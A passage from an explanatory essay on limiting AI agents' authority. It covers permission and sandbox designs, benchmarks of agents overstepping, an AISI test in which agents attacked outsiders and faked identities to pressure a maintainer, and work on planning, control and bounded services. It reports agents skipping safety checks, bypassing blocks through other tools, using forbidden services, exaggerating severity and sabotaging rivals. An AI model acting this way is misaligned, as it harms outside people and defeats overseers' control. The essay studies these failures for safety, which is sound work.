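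Suppose an engineer asks the agent to correct the script that cleans the build cache. The agent writes a correction and wants to send it to the company's code repository with Git, a program that developers use to share code. The call goes through these steps:

1. Before the agent starts reasoning, the system looks up the engineer's role. The role determines which tools, memories and credentials are available for this request, so a junior user can't borrow an administrator's powers through the agent.
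2. The agent proposes the call. Because it would change something, it waits for a person's approval. The agent can read data without approval, and the system blocks deletions altogether.
3. After approval, Git runs as a new process in a *microVM*, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent's reasoning runs elsewhere, and code in the microVM can't alter the controls.
4. Git asks for a credential in the usual way but receives a placeholder. The placeholder works only for this call, this repository and this operation, and only once.
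5. A network proxy outside the microVM checks the placeholder, swaps it for a real, short-lived credential and forwards the request.
6. The result returns to the agent, and the system ends the process.

An attacker who took control of the microVM would find no long-lived credentials to steal. According to Microsoft's documentation, each tool-call token works only once, and the underlying identity tokens last about an hour.

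A policy language could allow or refuse some tool calls before anyone has to approve them. One example is Progent (Shi et al., 2025), which *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes as a guard outside the model that grants each tool call the least privilege it needs. For the Git call, a rule might allow changes to one branch of one repository and refuse all other changes.

Microsoft adopted its design after several failures that involved no attacker. In one, the agent had no tool to read a screenshot it needed, so it uploaded the image to a free online text-recognition service. Its instructions prohibited this, but the network allowed it. According to the August account, the agent's environment now blocks outbound connections by default. But Microsoft's documentation lists unrestricted outbound access as the default and recommends a stricter setting for production, so customers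 may have to turn this protection on themselves.

Another failure shows how harm can arise when an agent's access is broader than its authority. The agent was told to shut down virtual machines, but only if all five safety checks passed. During one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which shutting down had been safe, and went ahead. Its credential was valid and allowed the shutdown whether or not the checks had passed, so better protection of credentials would have made no difference.

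Microsoft also found that the agent could sometimes carry out a blocked action through a different tool that bypassed the check. This is another example of the nearest unblocked strategy, and a reason to put limits close to what they protect. If the storage system itself blocks the deletion of a file, the limit holds whichever tool sent the command.

### How often agents exceed their authority

Agents often have to infer the limits of their authority from a short request. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of tasks involving private data, measures how much more agents do than a request requires. It covers eight areas, such as banking and healthcare, with six tools in each. For every task, annotators identified the smallest set of tools that would satisfy the request. For example, a request for a bank balance requires one tool, but an agent might also retrieve the user's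 transactions and card details.

The researchers wrote a precise, a moderate and a vague version of each request and tested seven models on 720 requests. The models used almost exactly the tools they needed for precise requests, but 2.7 times as many as they needed for vague ones.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest that agents behave as if leaving out a useful tool were much worse than using an unnecessary one. Let $\theta$ be the probability that a tool is necessary, $c^-$ the cost of leaving out a necessary tool and $c^+$ the cost of using an unnecessary one. Using the tool has the lower expected cost when

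$$\theta>\frac{c^+}{c^-+c^+}.$$

If leaving out a necessary tool is nine times as bad as using an unnecessary one, the agent should use any tool with more than a 10% chance of being necessary. When a request is vague, many tools pass that threshold. The researchers offer this as an interpretation of the results, not as a description of what happens inside the models.

The benchmark defines authority strictly. It assigns the same minimal set of tools to all three versions of a request, although someone who asks a vague question may well want a fuller answer. Annotators judged most of the extra calls unwanted or neutral, but this was clearest for precise requests. The figure of 2.7 therefore partly measures the difference between what the benchmark allows for a vague request and what a helpful assistant would take that request to permit.

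Zhang, Li and colleagues built *AuthorizationBench* to cover a broader range of overstepping. They developed 44 real cases into 286 tasks, each with a list of actions outside the user's authorisation. The sandbox deliberately left those actions possible, but each task could also be finished in a permitted way. They tested four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and with three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and software.

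More reasoning barely changed the average rate of overstepping, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Agents also overstepped about as often when this had directly harmful consequences (17.9%) as when it did not (20.8%). Ordinary pressures led to more overstepping (23.5%) than malicious instructions planted in the environment did (17.6%). Defences against prompt injection, such as CaMeL, would therefore fail to prevent much of the overstepping.

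Clear limits help a great deal when the agent can do its job within them. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports tests of three coding agents on 128 tasks each. Given the original requests, the agents made changes outside their authority in 13, 54 and 24 tasks. After the researchers stated what each agent was allowed to change, no agent did so in any task.

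*ScopeBench* tests what happens when a stated limit makes the task impossible. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) built 30 security-testing tasks in simulated web applications and ran each with and without limits. In one task, an agent with an ordinary helpdesk account has to retrieve a code from a ticket it can't read. It can succeed only by reassigning the ticket to itself, which the version with limits forbids.

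Any agent that submits the code under those limits must have broken them. Agents submitted it in 227 of 1,440 limited runs. A language model examined the other runs and found 331 more violations, including 46 in which the agent had obtained the code but not submitted it. The estimated share of limited runs with a violation ranged from 13.3% to 65.6% across eight models.

An expert checked 100 of the runs without a submitted code. The judge had missed no violations, but 14 of the 50 runs it had flagged contained none. Adjusting for these errors lowers the range to between 4.4% and 61.9%. Caldwell and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for ordinary work, where an agent usually has a permitted way to finish. Restating the limits as a formal set of rules made no significant difference overall.

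### Whether more capable agents overstep more

Caldwell and colleagues emphasise that a model's capability doesn't determine whether it respects limits. Their results are as follows:

| Model | Tasks solved without limits | Limited runs with an estimated violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 30.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67.8% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.0% |
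| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 39.4% |
| Trinity Large Thinking | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 24.4% |

Opus 4.8 solved more tasks than Sonnet 4.6 but broke the limits less than half as often.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, finding that models that completed more tasks generally overstepped their authority more. They gave 13 models 648 tasks, each with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. Llama 4 Maverick completed 26.9% of tasks and overstepped in 2.9% of runs, while the six models that completed at least 90% overstepped in 43.4% to 60.5%.

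The two sets of results are more consistent than they seem. Across all eight models in the table, capability and violations correlate at about 0.7, a figure that Caldwell and colleagues don't report. Without the two weakest models, the correlation falls to about 0.2. Similarly, the six best models in the study by Cao and colleagues differed by barely two percentage points in task success but by 17 in overstepping, and the largest Qwen model overstepped least of the six. Weak agents may overstep less because they often don't get far enough to do so, while overstepping among capable agents may depend on something else, such as how developers trained them.

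The rates that Cao and colleagues found don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use, because the researchers generally kept a task only if agents had taken a shortcut in at least two of eight trial runs. One of the two models in those trials, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, later had the highest rate of overstepping, perhaps partly because its own shortcuts had helped determine which tasks were kept. A reviewer also judged the permitted route feasible in only 14 of the 20 tasks they examined. Still, agents finished within their authority in at least one run on 86% of the tasks analysed, so overstepping was usually avoidable.

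### A security test with open internet access

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tested agents that had access to far more than they were authorised to use. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. AISI gave them internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models.

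In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

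The sandbox worked as designed, and no agent tried to break out of it, but the internet connection AISI had provided for downloads also let agents contact strangers. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure rather than a containment failure, where an agent defeats the controls. In other tests in 2026, agents running OpenAI and Anthropic models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems (Bhushan, 2026; Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

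Faulty instructions explain part of what happened in AISI's test. In some runs, they led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within its limits, much like the dead ends in ScopeBench. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed. Nobody had specifically told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not previously thought that models with alignment training clearly needed such instructions.

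Better instructions might not have prevented the incident. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed it in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

The unauthorized actions began on 25 July, but AISI discovered them only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour. It has since begun adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and its staff must now justify internet access for each test. An allowlist of download sites would have blocked most ways to contact strangers, though some sites that host useful tools also let users post messages.

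### Blocked work and tired reviewers

Permissions often block legitimate work as well. Microsoft's rule against deletions would stop its agent from clearing the build cache. In the study of coding agents with explicit limits, the agents no longer proposed anything outside their authority, but the permission checker wrongly blocked about 6%, 1% and 0% of actions for the three products. Because those runs contained no unauthorized actions, they can't be used to estimate how many the checker would have missed.

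Changing how an agent works can reduce its usefulness much more. When Cao and colleagues separated planning from execution for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the share of runs in which the model overstepped its authority fell from 61% to 8%. But among the runs in which it stayed within its authority, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%.

Asking a person to approve an action is more flexible than blocking it, provided the person pays attention. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident, and reviewers who see too many harmless requests may start approving everything without reading it, a problem known as *approval fatigue*. Microsoft argues that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is still operating the system one click at a time. It does not report how often its reviewers approve bad requests, so the size of this problem is unclear.

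An agent can make fewer confirmation requests by asking only about actions that are hard to reverse. *Small agents should know what their tools do* sorts tools by whether they only calculate, read data, make correctable changes or do something that people can't take back. Only tools in the last group need confirmation. Sending an email belongs in that group because the recipients may read it before anyone can correct it. The agent could move a meeting without asking but would have to ask before cancelling one.

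Every deletion in the build cache would still need approval if the files had no backup. A reviewer who saw only a file's name and size would have as little information as the agent.

Microsoft is building a separate guard that would judge each action by the operation, its target and the evidence for it. Low-risk actions would go ahead, while actions with missing or outdated evidence would go to a person. The guard would have stopped the agent that skipped two safety checks, if it had detected that the checks were missing. Microsoft describes this part of the design as the least settled.

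Consulting the user seems to help. In AuthorizationBench, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authority in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. But the agents chose whether to ask, so the lower rate may only show that more careful agents ask more often. The simulated user also refused every unauthorised proposal, whereas a real user might tire of requests and approve some.

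A person's genuine approval can accidentally widen an agent's authority. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes security tests in which people worked with language models. In one session, the model suggested testing a network outside the agreed limits, and the participant chose that option. The model treated the choice as authorisation and continued even after recognising that the original limits excluded the network.

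### Effects that spread after a permitted action

A permission check determines whether an action can go ahead, but it doesn't control what other people and systems do next. In AISI's test, the agent couldn't add code to the project directly, so it used fake identities to try to make use of the maintainer's access. Another agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. Isolating each agent from AISI's own systems didn't prevent this, because the agents could all read the same public site.

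Designers can keep access from growing when one agent passes work to another. Bhushan recommends that each agent or tool in a chain receive no more authority than the one that called it, and Microsoft has a similar rule for users of its shared agent. Such rules can't limit what people do after an agent persuades them.

Kanchi tested how much harm can remain when software enforces authority as well as access. Two agents were each responsible for resolving one simulated security incident before a deadline, but each had permission to change both incidents. Both agents needed the same limited resource, which went first to the incident with the higher severity rating. The deadlines left enough time for both agents to finish.

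Without enforcement, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.5 interfered with the other agent's incident in 27 of 40 runs, and the other agent missed its deadline in 15. Kanchi added a program that checked every action against a record of which agent was responsible for each incident. The interference stopped, and both agents finished on time in all 40 runs. The restriction made the whole system more useful, although it gave an agent trying to beat its rival fewer options.

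A language model that checked the same record also blocked all the interference, but one agent still missed its deadline. A rival agent had exaggerated the severity of its own incident, which it was allowed to edit, and so got the shared resource first. The strict program would have allowed this too, because both defences checked only whose incident an action changed. A penalty on side effects could in principle discourage such exaggeration, but the system would need to predict the resulting delay.

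The list of actions an agent sees also affects what it does. In a related experiment on software releases, each of three models competed with a copy of itself and could sabotage the copy's work. When the list of suggested actions left out sabotage, no model sabotaged its copy in any run, although the tool for it was still available. When the list included sabotage and its benefit to the agent, Sonnet 4.5 chose it in all 52 runs. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never interfered in 100 runs across both settings. Their stated reasons mostly concerned harm and fairness, and only about 28% mentioned that the other agent's work wasn't theirs to change.

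## Whether restrictions hold when planning is learned

Permissions and sandboxes can restrict a system that nobody understands. Other restrictions, such as a shield inside the search, a planning world that stops after ten steps or a cap on concepts, require a planner that engineers can find and alter. No programmer wrote a planner into a language model, so these restrictions could apply to a language model only if training has produced a planner with recognisable parts.

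The optimisation-bounding proposal assumes that restrictions will hold even when planning is learned. On this view, any general intelligence needs concepts, a predictive model of the world and some loop that searches for plans, and only a few elegant designs combine these parts, much as there are only a few clean ways to write an interpreter for the programming language Lisp. If so, engineers who could describe the parts in general terms could restrict them in any system, whatever its code or training.

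### Plans inside language models

Researchers have begun to look for planning inside real networks, but so far mostly for very small plans. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. They built an approximate copy of the model out of *features*, units of internal activity that often represent one recognisable concept. They traced how the features influenced one another, then tested their account by changing the original model's internal activity.

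Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. So the model had picked an ending and written towards it, although it produces text one piece at a time. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

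Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter test for hidden planning. An internal representation must cause the model both to produce a particular later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model must write "an" before "accountant". Of the five Qwen-3 models tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, planned consistently in this sense. Switching off its "accountant" features made it less likely to write "an". Strengthening the corresponding features in models that had failed made those models more likely to write "an", so the mid-sized models seem to have had part of the mechanism. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones rarely shaped the rest of the line around it.

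These results show that the model plans, but they don't show a separate planning module. The features that carried the plan seem to be ordinary word features, which are also active when the model isn't planning. Removing the "accountant" feature would probably damage the model's understanding of text about accountants without stopping it from planning towards any other word.

The mechanism also differs between models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) replaced a model's internal activity at the line break with activity from a run with a different rhyme. This switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, even though a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the activity there. Those two models kept relying on the last word of the first line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025)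 reports that the much smaller Gemma-2-2B solves the rhyming task by improvising, with no sign of an intermediate plan.

The Gemma-3 result is the most encouraging one for restricting a learned planner. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five *attention heads*, components that move information from one position in the text to another. But a restriction on the line break would do nothing in Qwen or Llama, and engineers who relied on the classifier would wrongly conclude that they had found the right place to restrict.

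There may be only a few elegant ways to build a mind, but some evidence also suggests that training can settle on an inelegant one that works. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one set of features roughly estimates the total while another works out the last digit, and the model combines them to get 95. When asked how it did this, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school.

None of this refutes the bet, because a couplet is a very short plan and larger plans might pass through a common mechanism that nobody has found yet. The studies support the part of the bet that says networks contain concepts researchers can locate and alter, but not the part restrictions need most, that every plan must pass through one planning loop.

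### How long a plan a transformer can compute

Even if nobody can find the planner, the network's architecture might limit it. Most language models are *transformers*, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) derives a limit on plan length from how much information those layers can carry.

Suppose a planning problem has $s$ possible states and $a$ possible actions. Naming the current state and the next action takes $\log s+\log a$ bits. If the network has $L$ layers and its internal state at each position contains $w$ numbers, each layer can pass on roughly $\log w$ bits that depend on the result of the layer before. Over $m$ written reasoning steps, the budget is about $mL\log w$ bits, so the plan can have at most about

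$$\frac{mL\log w}{\log s+\log a}$$

steps. Guo also argues that accuracy collapses when a chain of reasoning gets too long, which limits the useful size of $m$. The resulting bound on the longest reliable plan is

$$\ell^*=O\!\left(\frac{L^2\log w}{\log s+\log a}\right).$$

The $O$ means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The published proof, which is a sketch, lets $m$ grow only in proportion to $\log w$. The same arithmetic would then put $L(\log w)^2$ in the numerator, which is a lower ceiling for most networks.

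Guo applies the bound to a toy problem of stacking four blocks, which has 73 states and 12 actions, so each planning step uses about 9.8 bits. For a network with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 1,257 steps if the missing constant is 1. Guo estimates the ceiling at 89 steps, but the models managed between 1.4 and 1.8. Accounting for known problems, such as a mismatch with the training data, reduces the estimate to about 31, which is still 17 times too high. The bound may describe how planning capacity grows with network size, but it is far too loose to use as a safety limit.

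Writing out the reasoning loosens the limit because the network reads its own text back. Each new piece of text gives it another pass through all its layers, starting from an intermediate result it has already worked out. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how much this helps, using a puzzle in which several equally long paths lead out from one point. The model is given the end of one path and must name the first stop on it, so it has to trace the path all the way back.

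| Model and method | Longest path solved above chance |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch, no written reasoning | 3 steps |
| GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned on one path length, no written reasoning | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, shown examples, no written reasoning | 7 steps |
| Models taught to write out the backtracking | 20 steps, the longest tried |

Xu and colleagues see this as good news for oversight, because a model that needs a long plan may have to write it where people can read it. However, they measured what models learn when training rewards only the final answer, and models may be able to learn more. Models trained on five-step paths could then solve paths of up to eight steps. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers trained on a mix of easy and hard problems learned to plan at least 15 steps ahead in a single pass.

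A different architecture could also hide longer plans. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) tests a transformer that runs the same layers repeatedly without writing anything in between. It can follow a chain of $N$ links once it has at least $N$ internal passes. It trained on chains of up to five links and solved chains of eight perfectly, but did no better than chance on ten. Developers looking for better performance could therefore unintentionally remove the limit that oversight relies on.

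There may be no fixed limit on planning when a model writes out enough reasoning. *Planning with Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Malach that even very simple predictors, trained on written-out reasoning, can approximate anything a computer can calculate efficiently. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that text of length proportional to $|E|\log|V|$ is enough for a transformer to determine whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another, where $|E|$ is the number of links and $|V|$ the number of points. Transformers that wrote this much solved the problem perfectly in tests on networks of up to 35 points.

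In practice, mistakes still accumulate. If each step of reasoning has an independent 5% chance of error, a 20-step chain is free of errors only 36% of the time. Outside tools avoid much of this. A search program can track thousands of states without losing any, and Guo recommends handing long chains of reasoning to such a program. An agent that can write and run code can therefore plan much further ahead than its network can alone. But those plans pass through software that people can log and restrict, unlike plans made inside the network.

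### LeCun's explicit planner

Some researchers would rather build systems in which engineers know from the start where the planner is. Yann LeCun proposed one such design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) and later called the approach *objective-driven AI*. A learned world model predicts the results of a sequence of actions, and the planner searches for the sequence with the lowest total cost. Part of the cost comes from the task. Engineers can add *guardrail* costs, which the system can't change, for outcomes it should avoid. Another component, the critic, learns to estimate costs beyond the planner's horizon.

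This gives engineers a specific place to set a planning horizon or add a penalty, and these restrictions apply to every plan the system considers. In the build cache example, a plan that destroyed another team's work would receive a large penalty, so the planner would choose a different plan.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2023 that the design leaves its main safety problem unsolved. LeCun suggests building in costs that make the system behave well towards people, but nobody knows how to write such a cost as code. Engineers can easily write a cost for using too much electricity, because a meter measures it. A cost for destroying useful work is harder to write because it has to be computed from the learned world model's internal state, so someone has to find out how the model represents useful work, if it does at all. Engineers don't have to search for the planner in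 this design, but they still have to find the right concepts inside a trained network.

### Scientist AI

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors proposed *Scientist AI*, a system meant to predict without having goals. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and *affordances*, the ways a system can act. Their design restricts the last two but does not limit intelligence. This is almost the reverse of limiting the concepts a system can form, since the predictor should understand people, deception and its own effects as well as possible.

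Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, explain how training would keep goals out of the predictor. The training data separate what somebody claimed from what is true. If an engineer writes that a file is safe to delete, the data record that the engineer wrote this, and the predictor must estimate separately whether it is true. They hope the predictor will treat the goals and lies in human text as facts about the writers instead of learning to imitate them.

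Training is also *consequence-invariant*, meaning that it never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. For example, a bankruptcy forecast that causes the bankruptcy gets no reward for coming true. The counterfactual oracle addressed the problem of self-fulfilling predictions by rewarding only answers nobody read. People can read all of this predictor's answers, because it trains on a fixed dataset and its effects on the world don't feed back into training.

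A separate program, the *scaffold*, supplies whatever agency a task requires. Before the scaffold acts, the predictor estimates the probability of harm with and without the action. The system refuses if the action raises the log-odds of harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a threshold $\alpha$. If deleting a file would raise the probability that somebody loses work from 1% to 5%, the log-odds would rise from −4.60 to −2.94. This increase of about 1.65 exceeds a threshold of 1, so the system would block the deletion. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a similar check on an agent trying to install a software patch, and recommends adding other controls that don't depend on the predictor.

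The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, one whose misleading estimates would let serious harm past this check. At any step $t$ of training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor at step }t)\le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by how well they do on the training objective. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before training favours some predictors over others. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply this share. If one in a billion predictors in each group is dangerous and training makes them at most 1,000 times as common, the chance that training produces a dangerous one is at most one in a million.

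The inequality follows almost directly from these definitions, so the safety case depends on whether the two numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because the harms they consider require many false reassurances that fit together, which random errors would almost never produce. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest because nothing in training rewards harmful consequences. Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a measured value. A neural network uses the same weights to answer every question, so a single flaw could make it repeatedly underestimate one kind of harm. If training favoured that flaw, $C_{\text{bad}}$ could be large.

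The guarantee also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, prompt injection, agents built on top of the predictor, or several predictors that interact. Bengio and colleagues list requirements for an algorithm that sorts claims from facts, but they don't provide the algorithm itself.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) criticises the plan to use Scientist AI as a guard for a stronger agent. Its theorems imply that a weaker filter can't reliably block every harmful prompt. If the guard is about as capable as the agent, the paper asks why anyone would use the untrusted agent at all. The agent may still be useful because checking a plan often takes less computation than finding it, but this doesn't help if the agent can disguise harm better than its guard can detect it.

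LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to develop the idea, published the safety case in July 2026. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. The theory is therefore much more developed than the evidence from trained systems.

### Joining bounded services

A predictor without goals can't build anything by itself, and a planner with a short horizon can't finish a long project, so their usefulness depends on what people can make by combining them. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues that people could make almost anything this way. It describes advanced AI as many *services*, each performing a particular kind of task, such as translating text or checking a design. Developing new services is itself a service, so the collection could eventually cover every task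 people want done, without any single agent that pursues goals of its own.

One of Drexler's main examples is engineering design, where a large project breaks down into smaller tasks, such as proposing and testing options, that don't need an agent with broad goals. People who review the results add value because they know what they want. Drexler would limit each service's task and resources but not its knowledge, arguing that a translator can safely know a great deal about the world. Other proposals would instead remove concepts from a planner.

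Optimisation-bounding depends on a more ambitious version of the same hope. Each system would solve a local engineering problem, and together the solutions would amount to a *pivotal act*, a result decisive enough to change humanity's prospects with AI. But such a result, by definition, has a very large effect on the world. If each system plans only a short way ahead and has only a small effect, then whoever chooses the problems and combines the solutions must supply the long-range plan.

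That is the main objection to building useful systems from restricted parts. A standard result about planning shows how easily the long range can return. Let $V(s')$ be the most reward anyone could collect from state $s'$ onwards. A planner that looks only one step ahead and picks the action with the highest

$$r(s,a)+V(s')$$

chooses exactly as well as one that plans to the end (here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$). In Holtman's design, an agent with a ten-step horizon refused to build a tool that cost one unit and returned five at step 15. Suppose a separate forecasting service estimates that owning the tool is worth five units, and a coordinating program adds this to the agent's reward. Building the tool now scores $-1+5=4$, so the agent builds it. The planner still has a ten-step horizon, and the forecaster has no goals, but the combination pursues a distant reward.

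Drexler anticipates part of this. He argues that a system made of many rational agents need not behave like one agent that maximises a single score, and that collusion between AI systems is fragile and easy to disrupt. Both claims seem right about what designers can achieve, but they don't show that designers will achieve it. Drexler says that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such systems need more study.

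*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Bengio, September 2026) describes incidents, including cyberattacks, in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. These incidents show that coordination can arise without a designer intending it. They don't refute Drexler's proposal, because the agents were not the kind of bounded services he has in mind.

If people coordinate the restricted services, the long-range goals remain theirs, and the services can still save them a great deal of work. But people then limit how fast the system can run, which gives companies a reason to automate the coordination too.

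### Whether a general system can lack one ability

A more pessimistic argument is that restricted parts either can't do the valuable work or won't stay restricted. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 essay, starts from much the same premise as optimisation-bounding, that general intelligence has a single underlying structure, but draws the opposite conclusion. If inventing new physics and inventing new deceptions use the same machinery, nobody can remove one ability and keep the other. The essay compares trying to separate them to building a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.

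The argument runs as follows:

1. A system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing important in between.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to form any new concept and use it to pursue a goal.
3. A system with this ability can rebuild whatever concept or skill its designers removed.
4. A system without this ability can't make the discoveries that would justify building it.

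The first premise is the most doubtful. The essay draws an analogy with computers, which either can run any program or can't. A commenter replies that some very simple devices pass this threshold, so AI systems may have passed a similar one long ago. The commenter adds that skills such as planning and playing strategy games once seemed to need a general core, but engineers were able to build them separately. The author answers that people can understand the behaviour of every animal, however specialised, which suggests that human thinking differs in kind. Among the Qwen models, hidden planning improved gradually with size, which fits the commenter's view better, although the tasks were very simple.

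The third premise has more support. A planner with a flawed objective looks for the nearest unblocked strategy, and a learning system can rebuild a missing concept if the concept improves its predictions. Moonshot's model kept most of its gains in hacking despite the filtering, although filtering worked better for biology and medicine. Facts that can't be worked out from other information seem much easier to remove than skills that rely on the same mechanisms as useful work. Deception is probably one of these skills, which would make it hard to remove.

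A system able to rebuild a missing skill could still be prevented from doing so. The essay concedes this in a footnote about a second AI that deletes a particular programming skill whenever the first one develops it. The combined system would lack that skill without any flaw in its general intelligence. People are in a similar position, since they can reason about their instincts but can't simply rewrite them. A selective limit is therefore possible in principle, provided that something else keeps enforcing it and can recognise the forbidden skill in a new form. The author doubts that any enforcer could do this unless it were generally intelligent too, which would make it just as hard to trust.

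On the fourth premise, the essay described the language models of its time as producing only variations on what people already knew, a description that is now out of date. If today's models have crossed the threshold, as a defender of the essay could argue, crossing it did not bring the sudden break that the essay predicted, and developers have been able to study and adjust systems past it. The argument still gives good reason to distrust any restriction that relies on a capable system never rediscovering something, but much less reason to reject limits that software outside the system enforces.

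### The pressure to drop restrictions

Developers may abandon a restriction that works if it makes their systems less competitive. In an influential 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argued that agents would outcompete *tool AIs*, which only answer questions or make predictions and leave people to decide what to do with the output. The first reason is that people are slow and expensive, so a company gains by letting the system act for itself. The second is that agents can become more capable, because they can use resources better by choosing which data to gather and which calculations to run.

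Both predictions have held up well for general-purpose AI. Language models began as text predictors, and companies now use them as agents that write software, operate computers and repair online services. The second reason also fits the evidence on planning. A model that writes out its reasoning or runs a search program is choosing its own calculations. Xu and colleagues found that models solved paths of 20 steps when they wrote out their reasoning, but at most eight when they didn't. Specialised tools such as AlphaFold remain valuable, but they haven't removed the demand for agents.

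Drexler is more optimistic about competition and argues that it gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, even if they automate the work itself. A company can let software write its code and still decide which products to build. This distinction is useful but can be hard to maintain, because anyone who delegates a task without specifying the method also delegates some of the strategy. In AISI's security test, people chose the goal, a narrow technical challenge, and an agent chose to create false identities and pressure a stranger.

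Even if Gwern's argument is right, companies may keep some restrictions. Microsoft blocks its repair agent from deleting anything, and Moonshot gave up some of its model's hacking ability before release. Some restrictions also improve the result. Kanchi's agents all finished on time once software stopped them from interfering with each other, and Goldilocks' Law implies that limited optimisation can work better than no optimisation or full optimisation when the objective is flawed. Competition gives nobody a reason to drop a restriction that improves the result they care about, as long as they measure that result.

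They often measure a proxy instead. A company that looked only at the observed reward in MONA's programming experiment would have chosen ordinary training, even though the MONA models wrote better code. The pressure to drop a restriction is probably greatest when it guards against rare disasters. CaMeL, for example, made GPT-5.5 complete fewer tasks without any measurable gain in security. A customer comparing the two versions would see that loss immediately, but might wait years before CaMeL stopped an attack serious enough to justify it.
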